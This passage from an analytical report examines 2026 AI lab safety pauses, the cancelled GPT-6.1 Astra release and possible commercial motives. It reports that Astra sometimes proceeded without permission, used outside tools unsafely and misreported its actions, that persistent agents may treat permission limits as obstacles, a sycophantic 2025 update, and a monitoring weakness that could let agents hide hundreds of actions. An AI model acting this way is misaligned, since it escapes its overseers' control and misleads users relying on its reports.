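Outsiders have confirmed less of this than OpenAI has claimed. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups hadn't verified the repairs. Their review took place earlier in the year,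 so it doesn't show how good the defences were when training restarted.

OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A company can get credit for a pause until the public learns it has ended.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Unlike the pauses, this decision followed internal tests of the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't the model involved in the September incident.

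Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports an improvement in the model, which was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. A persistent agent finishes more work, but it may also treat a limit on its permissions as an obstacle to get around.

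The failed tests measured qualities that customers also care about. Someone who leaves an agent to work for hours needs an honest report afterwards, so a model that gives a false report is a worse product as well as more dangerous. OpenAI was also in the middle of its second pause, and would have had trouble explaining why, in the same month, it was selling a model known to exceed its authority.

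Even so, OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 Astra differently from the sycophantic update of April 2025. It launched that update although testers felt uneasy, as they had no measurement to support their concern. After withdrawing the update, the company promised to let deception block a launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. This fits the view that the lack of a test influenced the 2025 decision, although the much greater scrutiny OpenAI faced by 2026 may also explain the change.

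OpenAI soon replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have appeared, depending on which October date OpenAI had planned. Customers still had the original Astra in the meantime, so OpenAI lost only what the better model would have added. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut.

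ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20% less than the original Astra for ordinary use. OpenAI says it scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. It is the first publicly released model that OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tightened its limits on risky cyber requests at the same time. Judging whether holding back GPT-6.1 Astra made users safer would require comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

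### Commercial reasons for caution

The table lists other possible explanations for each decision. The decisions include the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced on 30 November.

| Decision | Before or after an incident | Was the problem already public? | Possible commercial reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | After | Yes | Customers' trust, liability and a possible listing |
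| OpenAI's slowing of Astra | Before any known harm by Astra | No, but the Hugging Face break-in was | The same |
| Anthropic's pauses in training and testing | After | Partly | Customers' trust and a planned listing |
| Meta's delay of Muse | Before, as far as Meta has said | No | Users' distrust of disobedient agents, and liability |
| OpenAI's second pause | After | No, but similar incidents were | A second failure within three months |
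| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release | No | Customers' need for honest, obedient agents |
| Anthropic's November delay | Before, according to Amodei | No known incident | Its reputation for safety |

A planned stock market listing gives executives reason to avoid another break-in, but also to show investors a new model and fast growth. In August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, so an imminent share sale is a poor explanation for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. However, OpenAI was still raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and those investors could also worry about lawsuits.

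Pausing can also put a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals pause too. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back training last summer, so each probably lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. But they had not announced any agreement to do this, and Anthropic kept its pause private until OpenAI had restarted its largest run. OpenAI therefore had no public assurance that its main competitor was slowing down.

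OpenAI complained that its September pause put it at a disadvantage. That is plausible for the weeks around the pause, but by mid-November the company was claiming better results than Anthropic at lower cost. OpenAI also says that its new safety requirements slow its releases. If they do, delays in months without a recent scandal will be better evidence of the requirements' effect than delays soon after one.

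Amodei's November delay is the hardest to explain as damage control, because he said that no security incident had prompted it, though Anthropic could still benefit from it because of its reputation for safety. The planned six-week delay is also longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, and a rival had just released a stronger model. Anthropic can show that it accepted the risk of losing business by keeping to the six weeks even if customers start to leave.
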